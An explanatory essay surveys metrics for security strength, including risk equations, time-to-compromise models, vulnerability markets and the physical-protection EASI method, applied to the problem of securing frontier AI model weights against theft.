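# Metrics and maturity models for measuring security strength

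## What a measure of security strength is supposed to tell

Security metrics measure how well a computer system resists attack. Managers use them to track a defence from year to year and to decide where to spend money, and outsiders use them to judge systems they cannot inspect. A maturity model is one such measure, which assigns an organisation a level based on how established and consistent its security practices are. Researchers and government bodies have proposed many metrics but have not settled on a common unit. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) traces the problem through successive American lists of hard research questions from 1999 to 2015 and finds it still open.

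Developers of the most capable AI models now face this problem in practice. Much of what they own lies in model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In April 2026 US senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine companies whether they could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna asked five companies about attempts on their weights and about their defences (Alper, Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, 2026). A plain assurance would not help these lawmakers much, because they would still need to know which attackers the company had in mind and how much those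 attackers would have to do to succeed.

Some developers have stated which attackers their security is meant to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 standard. *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. The test in Anthropic's policy that year, since rewritten, was whether the model was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". A revision of 14 May 2025 widened the test's exclusions to cover sophisticated insiders as well as any insider compromised by a state. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about which attackers the protections were meant to stop, but the test specified how well they should work only with the word "highly".

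### Strength, risk and compliance

Security strength is how much a defence can withstand from a stated attacker. It is easy to confuse with the risk of loss, and Julisch (2009), in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, pulls the two apart with an equation for the loss that an organisation should expect from attacks over some period:

expected loss = value × expected malice × vulnerability

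Value is the most that the owner could lose. Malice is the share of the possible damage, from 0 to 1, that attackers in the neighbourhood would choose to inflict. Only vulnerability is a property of the system itself, and Julisch reserves the name "security metric" for measures that fall as vulnerability rises. To compute vulnerability, he multiplies three numbers for each flaw and sums the results over all flaws. The three numbers are the probability that the flaw is present, the share of the system's value that it exposes, and one minus the difficulty of exploiting it.

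In a hypothetical example, a system guarding €10 million has two possible flaws. The first is present with probability 0.5, exposes 40 per cent of the value and has difficulty 0.9, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02. The second is present with probability 0.2, exposes all of the value and has difficulty 0.5, so it contributes 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. With an expected malice of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.12 × 0.3 × €10 million = €360,000. If the same system guarded €100 million, its strength would be the same but the risk would be ten times higher, with an expected loss of €3.6 million.

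The separation is less clean than Julisch makes it. He defines a flaw's difficulty by how the least skilled attacker who can exploit it ranks among the attackers present, so a difficulty of 0.9 means that about a tenth of them can exploit it. If professionals replace amateurs, the difficulty falls and the system becomes more "vulnerable" even though the system itself hasn't changed. Strength can therefore be given a value only for a specified group of attackers. Julisch's model also assumes that attackers do their damage in a single step and that their skill is independent of their malice. Both assumptions fit weight theft poorly, because it takes several steps and the most skilled attackers may well be the most determined.

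Compliance is the extent to which an organisation follows a set of rules. Julisch's example is the percentage of a company's units that use symmetric cryptography, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. A company could score 100 per cent and still have weak security if its units don't protect their keys, or score zero and have strong security if they use another sound method. The figure is useful to hardly anyone except a company whose rules require symmetric cryptography. Compliance is also easier to measure than strength, because an assessor can check whether procedures are followed, whereas strength is the result those procedures are meant to produce.

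### Scales, and the tests a measure must pass

What a score can be used for depends on its scale. A nominal scale sorts things into kinds: one theft began with a stolen password, another with a bribed employee. An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Maturity tiers are ordinal. Julisch found a metric in circulation that rates from 0 to 10 how far a firm has defined its security roles, and it is also ordinal, even though it uses numbers. A ratio scale has equal intervals and a zero that means none, so 40 minutes to break a password is twice as long as 20.

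People often average ordinal scores, but the averages mean very little. In another invented example, firm A reaches tier 1 for access control and tier 5 for monitoring, while firm B reaches tier 3 for both, so each averages 3. But the tiers only indicate order, so an assessor could equally well number them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which would put firm A ahead by 5.5 to 3. Numbering them 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 would put firm B ahead by 5 to 4. A ratio scale avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that the number matters. Security spending as a share of the IT budget is measured on a ratio scale, yet Julisch points out that nobody can say whether 5 per cent is good or bad.

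A measure must first be reliable, meaning that two competent assessors who examine the same system should arrive at the same score. Julisch calls a closely related property precision and shows that a count of virus alerts lacks it. The count rises when virus writers are more active, even if the system has not changed. An assessor could hold the attacks constant in a laboratory, but then a badly defended system might score well only because the laboratory conditions were mild. He argues that most metrics that rely on live events face the same dilemma.

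In that laboratory the count would have lost its validity, the degree to which a measure tracks what it claims to track. Written procedures are a common source of this problem. People make mistakes and skip steps when they carry out a process by hand, so a score based on the documents may describe a process that nobody follows. Incident counts have a different weakness, because they depend on how well a firm detects incidents. Julisch cites an estimate that organisations detect only about 10 per cent of their incidents, so a firm that improves its monitoring may look worse.

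A measure of security strength should also predict breaches, meaning that organisations with better scores should go on to suffer fewer of them. A measure could be valid and still predict poorly, because a breach needs an attacker as well as a weakness. An organisation with weak defences won't be breached if no one attacks it, and one with strong defences may be breached if a foreign intelligence service targets it for years. A fair test therefore has to compare organisations that face roughly the same attackers, and data on who is attacking whom are hard to get.

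### Why a key has a number and a network does not

Cryptography comes closest to meeting all these demands. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If the cipher is sound, an attacker who has an encrypted file and knows the cipher but lacks the key has no known method much better than trying keys one after another. On average, he will need to try half of them. Hypothetical machines testing 10^18 keys a second would take about eleven trillion years to try them all. The effort an attacker must spend to succeed is called the work factor. It is measured on a ratio scale, each extra bit doubles it, and any two assessors will compute the same figure.

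The figure holds because the attack is well defined. Pendleton and colleagues credit cryptographers with great success in measuring such building blocks, but note that the formal analysis assumes the keys have not been exposed. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that came to light in 2014, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory that could contain keys, and an attacker who obtained a key this way had no need to guess it. Pendleton and colleagues count this as a failure of the system around the cipher, and judge that the measurement of whole systems lags far behind that of building blocks.

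People choose their passwords, so some passwords are more likely than others, and the number of guesses needed to find one depends on the order in which the attacker tries them. Researchers therefore measure a password's strength by how many guesses a particular cracking program needs to recover it. The survey ranks this among the better understood metrics, but warns that different programs can give very different results and that a defender who is unsure what attacker to expect should consider several programs.

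An attacker has more choices against a company network. The survey models a network as a changing list of computers, each with its own flaws, including the user's readiness to click on a bad link. At any moment each computer is either secure or compromised, and the defender may be wrong about which. The attacker can also work outside the network. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways of attacking AI model weights in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-in. Strong defences against one category do not protect against the others.

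A sensible attacker takes the easiest route that works, so the work factor of a network is the effort its easiest route requires. Nobody has a full list of routes. Some use zero-days, software flaws that the vendor and the defenders do not yet know about, and RAND's researchers assume that capable attackers also have methods which the experts they consulted had never seen. Counting an unknown route could lower the work factor but never raise it, so a figure calculated from the known routes is at best an upper limit. A cipher has the same problem in principle, since a mathematician might find a shortcut. But a standard cipher is fixed and published, and specialists everywhere have tried to break it, whereas each company's network is different and changes from week to week.

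### What weights are, and how a theft unfolds

Weights are what CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* calls "the billions of numerical parameters" that training adjusts and that represent a model's knowledge. Training is expensive. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Using the weights is cheap by comparison. A thief needs computing power and a description of the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which he may be able to infer from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in server memory, describes a competitor's marginal cost of serving a stolen model as negligible. The senators' letter compares stealing weights to taking a finished product rather than the blueprint that other spies take.

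No one can recall a copied file of model weights, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card number and a firm can change a stolen password. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the developer also loses control over how people use the model, since it can no longer watch for misuse or close an account, and that the thief can remove the safeguards added in training. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but RAND had earlier counted one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had permanently leaked. RAND cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

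Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a copy takes time to move. For example, two terabytes would take a little over two days to leave through a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, and about half an hour at a gigabyte a second. But the defender can't keep the weights offline, because customers expect to query the model at all hours. A thief can hide the stolen data in that traffic, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names the huge daily number of legitimate calls as his main advantage.

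In outline a theft has four stages. The attacker first gains entry, perhaps through a flaw in an office program, an employee's stolen password or a supplier's equipment. He then moves from that foothold to other machines and collects wider permissions as he goes. Next he gets access to the weights, either in storage or in the memory of a machine that is running the model. Last comes exfiltration, the copying of the data to somewhere outside the company's control. Some thieves can skip stages. An engineer with permission to read the weights begins at the third, and a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server may save an intruder most of the journey. (Rivals can also train a model of their own on the answers of someone else's, a practice called distillation, which Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of. It yields an imitation and leaves the original file where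 it was.)

Scores for each stage can be multiplied into an overall score only if success at one stage doesn't affect the next. In that case, an attacker with an even chance at each of the four stages (an invented figure) would get through all of them one time in sixteen. But an administrator's stolen password may open three stages at once.

### The rival measures

One school defines strength as the money, time or skill that an attack requires. Another asks whether the defenders will detect an intruder in time to stop him. Maturity models rank the organisation's practices. Insurers, rating firms and some researchers compare many organisations to estimate the probability that one with given features will suffer a breach. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a system by the most capable class of attacker that it should thwart. Some sceptics doubt that security strength can be measured at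 all.

These approaches can rank the same two companies in opposite order. A company with thorough, well-rehearsed procedures and one forgotten copy of its weights would score well on maturity but badly on the attacker's cost. The approaches differ most over what counts as evidence. Those who work from breach records can check a score against what happened later, but only for attacks that somebody noticed, and RAND argues that such records systematically understate the most advanced operations. RAND also distrusts prices, because a state that has already built its tools pays far less than the market price for one more attack. RAND's own levels account for such states but rest largely on the judgement of experts, who agreed less about the most capable attackers than about the others.

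## Measuring strength by the attacker's cost and time

The number of past break-ins to a system depends on how many people tried as well as how hard it was to break into. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed separating the two by measuring how much effort an attacker has to spend before achieving a breach. They borrowed the idea from reliability engineering, which measures how long a machine or program runs before it fails. The US Defense Department's 1985 "Orange Book" graded computer systems by the safeguards built into them, but Littlewood and colleagues objected that nobody could tell from a higher grade whether a system was harder to break into.

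### Why effort and not time

Reliability engineers can usually work with time because a machine in use is always at some risk of failing, whereas deliberate breaches only happen when someone attacks. Sometimes the clock has nothing useful to measure: a bribe works or fails at once, and its chance of success depends on its size. A programmer who plants malicious code during development does nearly all his work before the system goes into service. An attacker may also practise on another machine, out of the owner's sight. Littlewood and colleagues therefore let effort stand for everything the attacker spends, including money, hours, experience and ability. (Some product evaluators do something similar when they award points for the difficulty of an attack.)

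If E is the effort that the next breach will require, the system's strength is the function

R(x) = P(E > x)

which gives the probability that the system survives an attack of effort x. Suppose, as an invented example, that the unit of effort is an hour of skilled work and that R(100) = 0.9. Nine in ten attacks of a hundred hours would then fail.

Measuring the effort needed to breach a system comes very close to the plain meaning of security strength. If a unit of effort can be defined, the result lies on a ratio scale. The measure also keeps strength separate from risk, since predicting how many breaches will occur next year requires a separate forecast of how much effort attackers will spend. Attackers will weigh that effort against what they hope to gain, so a defence can be good enough without being unbreakable if breaking it takes more effort than the prize is worth.

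Calculating numbers from the definition requires knowing the shape of R(x). The simplest choice from reliability engineering is the exponential, R(x) = exp(−λx). Under this assumption, the next hour of effort has the same chance of success whether the attacker has just begun or has been working for a month. The mean effort to a breach is 1/λ, which determines the whole curve. With a mean of 100 hours, the system would survive 90 per cent of ten-hour attacks, 37 per cent of 100-hour attacks and 5 per cent of 300-hour attacks.

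Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attackers would behave so evenly. A sensible attacker tries his best ideas first, so each further hour should be less likely to succeed than the one before. But he also learns from his failures, which should make later hours more likely to succeed. The researchers thought that these two tendencies might cancel out, and that an owner who faces a long series of small attacks by different people might see something close to an exponential distribution even if no single attacker produces one. They also considered that some systems might withstand unlimited effort, in which case R(x) never falls to zero and the mean effort to a breach is infinite.

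The exponential also implies that only attackers' total effort counts if they work independently and all succeed at the same constant rate. This matters for model weights because a thousand amateurs who spend an hour each would be as dangerous as one team that spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether this was reasonable. It can hardly be so for a well-defended system, because the amateurs will mostly try the same few tricks, while the team can spend its last 900 hours on something new.

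### What attackers did in experiments and in the field

Some of the same researchers soon tested the idea by letting 13 final-year students attack a working network at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993, *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*). The network had 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server. The students had ordinary accounts and could touch the workstations but not the server. Over seven weeks they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

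About two-thirds of the methods were standard. Nine students tried restarting a workstation in a mode that would make them its administrator, and all succeeded. Seven of them then gained full control of the whole system. Six ran password-guessing programs, and four of those reported success. One student recorded what other people typed and collected 28 passwords, including the system owner's.

The experimenters had more trouble measuring effort. They chose students of similar skill because they did not know how to combine skill and hours in one number. Some students counted the restart and the takeover of the server as one breach, while others counted them as two, and some attacks went unreported. The experimenters concluded that the totals were not particularly meaningful in themselves. Their automatic log recorded more than 73,000 commands and programs, but the students' software had launched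 most of these, so the count was a poor measure of the students' effort.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to suggest that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase the attacker rarely succeeds, and a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach at this stage to luck. In the standard attack phase he tries methods that others have developed, and his chances are much better. They fall again in the innovative phase, when he has to invent his own. Breaches in the standard attack phase looked statistically alike, and the times between them followed an exponential distribution, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that the usual methods of reliability modelling might work for security.

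That is encouraging for anyone defending an ordinary office network against people with common tools, but it is weaker evidence about weight theft. The students in the pilot experiment were legitimate users of a network with modest security, and its administrator normally stepped in only when something stopped working. A state attacker trying to steal a frontier model would probably exhaust the standard methods quickly and do most of its work in the innovative phase, where breaches are rare and an experiment with students yields little data.

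The exponential distribution fitted less well outside the laboratory. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) examined the common assumption that intrusions follow a Poisson process, which implies exponential times between them. In records of detected intrusions on a large number of working computers, a log-normal distribution fitted the times better. A log-normal has a longer tail, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. The difference can matter a good deal to a defender. If two systems each have a mean time-to-compromise of 100 hours, but one follows an exponential distribution and the other a log-normal with a wide spread (a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, chosen for illustration), about 10 per cent of attackers would break into the first within ten hours and about 22 per cent into the second.

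Holm's result does not settle the question for effort, however, because the time between two intrusions on a working computer depends on how often people attack it as well as on how well it resists. Littlewood and colleagues had wanted to keep these separate. Even if resistance were steady, the gaps could be uneven if attackers came in waves. Defenders can still conclude from Holm that a mean time alone is a poor guide to how soon the early break-ins will come.

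### A formula for time-to-compromise

The owner of an industrial plant can't reasonably let students attack it for seven weeks. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory instead used the flaws that testers find on a machine to calculate how long an attacker would take to compromise it. They treated time as a measure of effort by assuming that the attacker works at a steady pace. The model places the attacker in one of three situations, depending on whether he has a usable exploit, which is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw.

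In the easiest situation he already has an exploit for one of the machine's known flaws. He then needs one working day on average (t₁). If he has no such exploit, he picks a known flaw and tries to find or write one, moving on to another flaw if he fails. Each try takes 5.8 days, which was then the average time from the announcement of a flaw to the appearance of exploit code, so this process takes 5.8 days times the expected number of tries (t₂). If none of the known flaws is any use to him, he has to wait for a new one or discover it himself (t₃). The expected time in days is

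T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

where P₁ is the probability that he has an exploit ready and u is the probability that he cannot use any of the known flaws. The model obtains these from three numbers: the count of known flaws on the machine (v), the count of exploits the attacker has ready (m) and the share of flaws that someone of his skill can exploit (s):

P₁ = 1 − exp(−vm/9,447)

u = (1 − s)^v

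t₃ = (1/s − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

The 9,447 is the number of distinct flaws in a public database at the time. The 30.42 is the average number of days between discoveries of flaws, which the team estimated from research on operating systems. Dividing by s lengthens the wait for less skilled attackers, who can't use most of the flaws discovered.

For example, an expert might attack a machine with 19 known flaws. He has 450 exploits ready, so P₁ = 1 − exp(−19 × 450/9,447), or about 0.60. The model assumes he can exploit any known flaw, so u is zero, the last term disappears and he needs only one try. His expected time is 1 × 0.60 + 5.8 × 0.40, or 2.9 days.

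Some of the parameters are based on very little evidence. The novice has 50 exploits because the Metasploit website offered 50 that were trivial to use, but the larger numbers for other attackers are assumptions. The team admitted that the one-day figure was somewhat arbitrary. One consultant had written that preparing a serious attack took a few days, while Jonsson's experiments suggested that pairs of non-professionals needed about four hours. To estimate the share of flaws that each attacker could exploit, the team's expert judged a sample of 20 and decided that a novice could exploit three. The model therefore used 193 days as a novice's expected wait for a usable new flaw. The wait would have been 295 days if the expert had judged two flaws exploitable, and 143 days with four.

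### Why fixing most of the flaws changed so little

McQueen and colleagues applied the formula to a small industrial control system, of the kind used to run equipment remotely, before and after security improvements. The attacker's target was the device that controls the physical equipment. After the improvements, the number of serious holes reported by a scanning program fell from 154 to 21, a drop of 86 per cent. Open ports, the points at which a machine accepts connections, fell from 298 to 95, and passwords became much stronger.

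The attacker did not have to deal with all of those machines. One of them, APPS1, had the most flaws that could give an attacker full control, both before and after the work, and the team took the path through it to be the easiest. Its flaws fell only from 19 to 11, or by 42 per cent. These are the times that McQueen and colleagues estimated for APPS1, in days:

| Attacker | Exploits ready | Share of flaws he can exploit | Before (19 flaws) | After (11 flaws) | No known flaws |
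|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

McQueen and colleagues report a gain of 13 to 30 per cent, but they calculate it as a share of the new, longer times. Measured against the original times, the increase is 15 to 43 per cent. The novice's published times also call for some caution. The printed formula comes close to the published times for the other three attackers, but for the novice it gives different figures, about 34 days before and 51 after.

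Either way, the attacker gained much more from the neglected machine than he lost from the repairs elsewhere. Closing a hundred holes on other machines doesn't slow him down while APPS1 remains the easiest route. The repairs to APPS1 also delayed him little, because he needs only one flaw. By the formula, an expert would take 2.9 days with 19 known flaws and still only 5.6 days with one. Removing that last flaw would raise his time to 21 days, because he would have to wait for someone to find another.

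Cruder measures give very different results for the same work. If a single known flaw is enough to make a system insecure, the improvements achieved nothing, because attackers could still get into APPS1 through 11 known flaws. A simple count of flaws across the system shows an improvement of 86 per cent. McQueen and colleagues thought the first measure too pessimistic and the count too optimistic, but they conceded that the first had some merit when a highly skilled attacker is determined to get into one particular site. A developer that fears a state attacker faces this kind of threat.

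McQueen and colleagues had not validated their times against real attacks. They acknowledged that the model ignores flaws shared by several machines, so it doesn't reduce the estimated time for an attacker who has already learned to break into a similar machine. It also assumes that exploits are spread evenly over all flaws. They said this was incorrect, because attackers are more likely to have exploits for flaws found on many systems. The model's constants also go out of date. The 5.8-day figure comes from a 2004 report, and AI agents that write exploits could make the real time much shorter.

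### From one machine to a network

An attacker who has compromised one machine has usually not yet reached his target. Leversage and Byres (2007), in *Comparing Electronic Battlefields*, extended the approach to whole networks by dividing a map of the network into attack zones. They adapted biologists' models of predators hunting prey and gave each zone its own state-space model, which describes the states an attacker can be in and the moves he can make between them. They then used Markov chains, in which the next move depends only on the attacker's present state, to identify the strategies that attackers are most likely to follow. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) describes an algorithm that estimates how long each state lasts and combines the results into an interval for the system's mean time-to-compromise. A manager can compare the intervals for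 different improvements and, among those that exceed some benchmark time, choose the one that costs least for the time it gives.

A made-up network shows why the zones matter. Suppose an intruder needs 6 days to get into a company's office network, 10 more to reach its research network and 4 more to reach the server that holds the weights, for a total of 20 days. The intruder could instead spend 9 days breaking into a supplier's direct connection to the research network and then 4 days reaching the server, for a total of 13. If the company doubles the time it takes to get from the office network to the research network, the office route takes 30 days, but the supplier route still takes 13.

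The sum, like any figure calculated from known routes, is at best an upper limit. Markov chains are also awkward for describing an attacker who remembers what he has tried and plans several moves ahead. McQueen and colleagues, discussing an earlier model, warned that the assumptions behind Markov chains don't necessarily apply to an intelligent adversary.

### Reading strength from prices

All of these models need someone to guess what attackers can do. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes the cost of breaking into a system as the metric and argues that a developer could measure it from the start of testing until the product is retired. Schechter thought developers had little reason to invest in security because buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. A reliable figure for the cost to break in would let the maker of a more secure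 product advertise that advantage.

A market in vulnerabilities would provide the estimate of cost. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes the proposal, in which a software producer offers a reward for each new flaw that anyone reports, before or after release, and varies the reward over time. Testers get the software free, so many people can look for flaws. Suppose a $50,000 reward goes unclaimed for a year while testers keep claiming $5,000 for flaws in a rival product. The first product is then probably harder to break. A tester who knows an easy way in has a financial incentive to report it, so the market gathers information that an outside assessor might never get. Ozment argues that such a market is best understood as an auction, and he uses auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to abuse.

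The market sets a price for a flaw in one product, though, and a thief may need exploits for several products in a row, or none if an employee will take a bribe. A reward may also go unclaimed because a tester found the flaw but sold it to someone who pays more.

Prices outside the producer's own market are even harder to interpret. An exploit for a popular phone may sell for more than one for obscure factory software because it works on more targets, even if both took equally long to develop. A black-market seller can sell the same exploit to several buyers, so each may pay less than it cost to make. Someone who sells to a criminal may also charge more for the legal risk, which is unrelated to how secure the software is. The asking price is at best an upper limit on what that one exploit costs an attacker who can buy it.

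### The cost of one more attack

Even if the price is accurate, RAND objects that a state has already paid for its tools, so one more attack costs far less than acquiring the full ability to attack. In a hypothetical case, a state that buys an exploit for $1 million and uses it on 50 targets spends $20,000 per target. The fifty-first target may cost even less, because the state pays only for staff time, though it also risks someone discovering the exploit and the vendor fixing the flaw.

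The risk of exposing the exploit can be expensive. Suppose each use has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it and a replacement would cost $1 million. One more attack then costs the state $20,000 in expected losses. If the target watches its network closely enough to raise that chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss is $200,000. So the marginal cost of an attack depends partly on the defender's ability to detect it.

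The same objection applies to time. In the Idaho model, an expert needs 21 days to break into a machine with no known flaws, because he starts looking for a new flaw only when the attack begins. A state that already has a suitable zero-day is effectively in the model's easiest situation, where an exploit is ready and the expected time is one day. A company could install every available fix and see its calculated time rise from 3 days to 21, but the time such an attacker needs would not change.

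Defenders can reply that they seldom need an exact figure. McQueen and colleagues regarded their numbers as approximations but thought they could still help an owner weigh an improvement's benefit against its cost. Leversage and Byres offered theirs as a comparative metric, and Ozment describes the vulnerability market as a way to create a relative one. If a model makes every attack look three times as expensive as it is, it still ranks the options correctly, and a manager with money for one repair can still pick the right one. The Idaho team, for example, could see that APPS1 should come next without knowing the exact number of days.

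This reply holds for many everyday decisions, but it works less well when the error differs from one option to another, as it does when attackers already own some of the tools. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million to develop for product A and $300,000 for product B. A state that already has an exploit for A but none for B will find A cheaper to attack, and a buyer who chose A because its exploit costs more to develop will have chosen badly. The buyer can't know this, because states keep their stocks of exploits secret. Comparisons are most reliable between two versions of the same system against the same kind of attacker.

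A developer of frontier models also has to decide whether its defences are strong enough, and it can't learn that from a ranking. Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to start with systems that need only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to test a model against. They noted that reliability engineers had notably little success in measuring the very high reliability that safety-critical software needs. A company that wants to know how many millions of dollars or months of work a state would need to steal its weights is asking about systems that need very high security, and researchers have very few breaches of such systems to learn from.

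## Measuring strength by whether defenders can respond in time

Nuclear sites also need very high security, and their owners can't wait to learn from a series of thefts. The engineers who protect these sites ask whether guards can reach an intruder before he finishes. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), training material from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, explains the method step by step. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* takes the same approach. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) summarises Garcia's view that deterrence has little value, and that a security system should therefore make detection likely enough, and delay the attacker long enough, that someone can respond.

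### The attacker's timeline

The analyst first chooses a target and a path, which is the ordered list of tasks an attacker must complete to reach it. The analyst then assigns each task a delay and a probability of detection. Detection requires a sensor to notice the attacker, the signal to reach the control room and someone there to judge the alarm genuine, so its probability is the product of the three steps' probabilities. For example, if a sensor notices 95 per cent of intruders, 99 per cent of its signals arrive and operators believe 80 per cent of the real alarms, the probability of detection is about 0.75. The analyst also needs the response time, which runs from the first alarm until enough guards are in position to block the intruder.

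In the course's main example, a saboteur wants to destroy a pump. Each task has a sensor that goes off only when he has completed the task.

| Task | Delay (seconds) | Probability of detection | Seconds left after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 | 0.1 | 308 |
| Get through the outer door | 84 | 0.6 | 224 |
| Get through the wall | 120 | 0.7 | 104 |
| Get through the inner door | 84 | 0.9 | 20 |
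| Destroy the pump | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

The guards need 120 seconds to respond. An alarm at the outer door leaves them 224 seconds, but an alarm at the wall leaves only 104. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, the last point on the path at which detection still leaves time to stop the attack. Only the sensors at the fence and the outer door can alert the guards in time. The saboteur evades both with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

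Total delay and the chance of eventual detection are simpler measures, but they would make this site look much safer than it is. The delays add up to 314 seconds, well over twice the response time, but the guards don't set out until they receive an alarm. The saboteur is certain to trigger an alarm only after the pump has been destroyed. Sandia National Laboratories therefore describes delay without prior detection as "not meaningful", except perhaps as a deterrent. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's training slides, *PPS Design* (2025), still listed "delay after detection" as a principle.

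If the owner of this site installs a fence that takes ten minutes to cut through, the total delay nearly triples, but the probability of interruption stays at 0.64 because the saboteur spends those ten minutes before any sensor can notice him. If the owner instead adds 30 seconds of delay at the pump, an alarm at the wall leaves 134 seconds to respond. The wall becomes the critical detection point, and the probability rises to 0.89.

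The course makes three improvements to the site at once. The guards respond in 40 seconds, the pump takes 50 seconds to destroy, and the outer door detects 90 per cent of intruders. Together, these changes raise the probability of interruption to 0.9973. The course notes that the owner probably doesn't need all three. By the same arithmetic, the faster response or the stronger pump alone would give 0.89, and the better door sensor alone would give 0.91.

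An attacker who knows the site will avoid detection until he reaches the critical detection point, even if this slows him down. After that he will hurry, because the guards can no longer respond to an alarm in time.

A typical site has hundreds of possible paths, and the course scores the whole site by the path with the lowest probability of interruption, assuming the attacker can find it. Because a thief also has to get out, training material from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, finds the critical detection point by counting backwards from the moment he climbs the fence to leave. A site with 100 ways in has 10,000 complete paths if he can leave by any of them, whichever one he used to enter.

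Interrupting an attacker doesn't guarantee that the guards will defeat him. The course therefore defines a system's effectiveness as the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability that the guards win the confrontation. One quick way of estimating this product uses a crude model of the fight, and the course's slides call it "now-discredited". In practice, analysts model the attacker's path in more detail and simulate the attack.

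### Allowing for uncertain times

The pump example treats every delay as fixed, but a nervous saboteur may fumble with a lock and guards may be at the far end of the site. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a method that allows for such variation and was simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For a path with one sensor, the formula is

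P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

where P(I) is the probability of interruption, P(D) is the probability of detection and P(C) is the probability that the message reaches the guards. P(R|A) is the probability that they arrive before the attacker finishes, given that they have received the alarm. Garcia's textbook presents the same method in an appendix, *EASI Model*.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, derive the last term. They assume that the attacker's remaining time and the guards' response time are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The guards' lead, which is the first time minus the second, then also follows a normal distribution. Its mean μ is the difference between the two means, and its standard deviation σ is the square root of the sum of the two variances. The guards succeed if their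 lead is above zero, so

P(R|A) = Φ(μ/σ) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7μ/σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the expression on the right is the approximation that the calculators used.

For example, suppose an attacker has 300 seconds of work left when a sensor detects him and the guards take 240 seconds to respond. These figures are averages, invented for illustration, and each has a standard deviation of 30 per cent, or 90 and 72 seconds. The guards' average lead is 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of √(90² + 72²), or about 115. Then μ/σ is 0.52 and the guards arrive in time with probability 0.70. If the probability of detection is 0.9 and the probability of communication is 0.95, the probability of interruption is

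0.9 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.60

The defenders are a minute ahead on average but still fail to stop about two attackers in five. In about 15 per cent of attacks they never receive an alarm, and in about 26 per cent they receive it but arrive too late. Halving the standard deviations without changing the averages would raise the probability of interruption to about 0.73.

When a path has several sensors, EASI adds up the contributions of each:

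P(I) = P(A₁)P(R|A₁) + [1 − P(A₁)]P(A₂)P(R|A₂) + …

where P(A) is the probability of detection times the probability of communication. A later sensor contributes only if the earlier ones have failed to alert the guards. The time the attacker spends before reaching the first sensor doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Bennett and Sasser work through a case in which the best sensors contribute the least. A saboteur crosses open ground watched by a camera, which has a 0.3 chance of detecting him, and then breaks through two doors whose sensors each have a 0.97 chance. The guards need about four minutes to respond. When the camera raises the alarm, the saboteur still has 7.6 minutes of work left, compared with 3.6 minutes for the first door sensor and six seconds for the second. The guards have a 0.35 chance of interrupting him, which would fall to 0.11 with the door sensors alone. Raising the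 camera's detection probability to 0.8 increases the chance of interruption to 0.75. Halving the response time instead increases it to 0.91, because the first door sensor then gives the guards enough warning.

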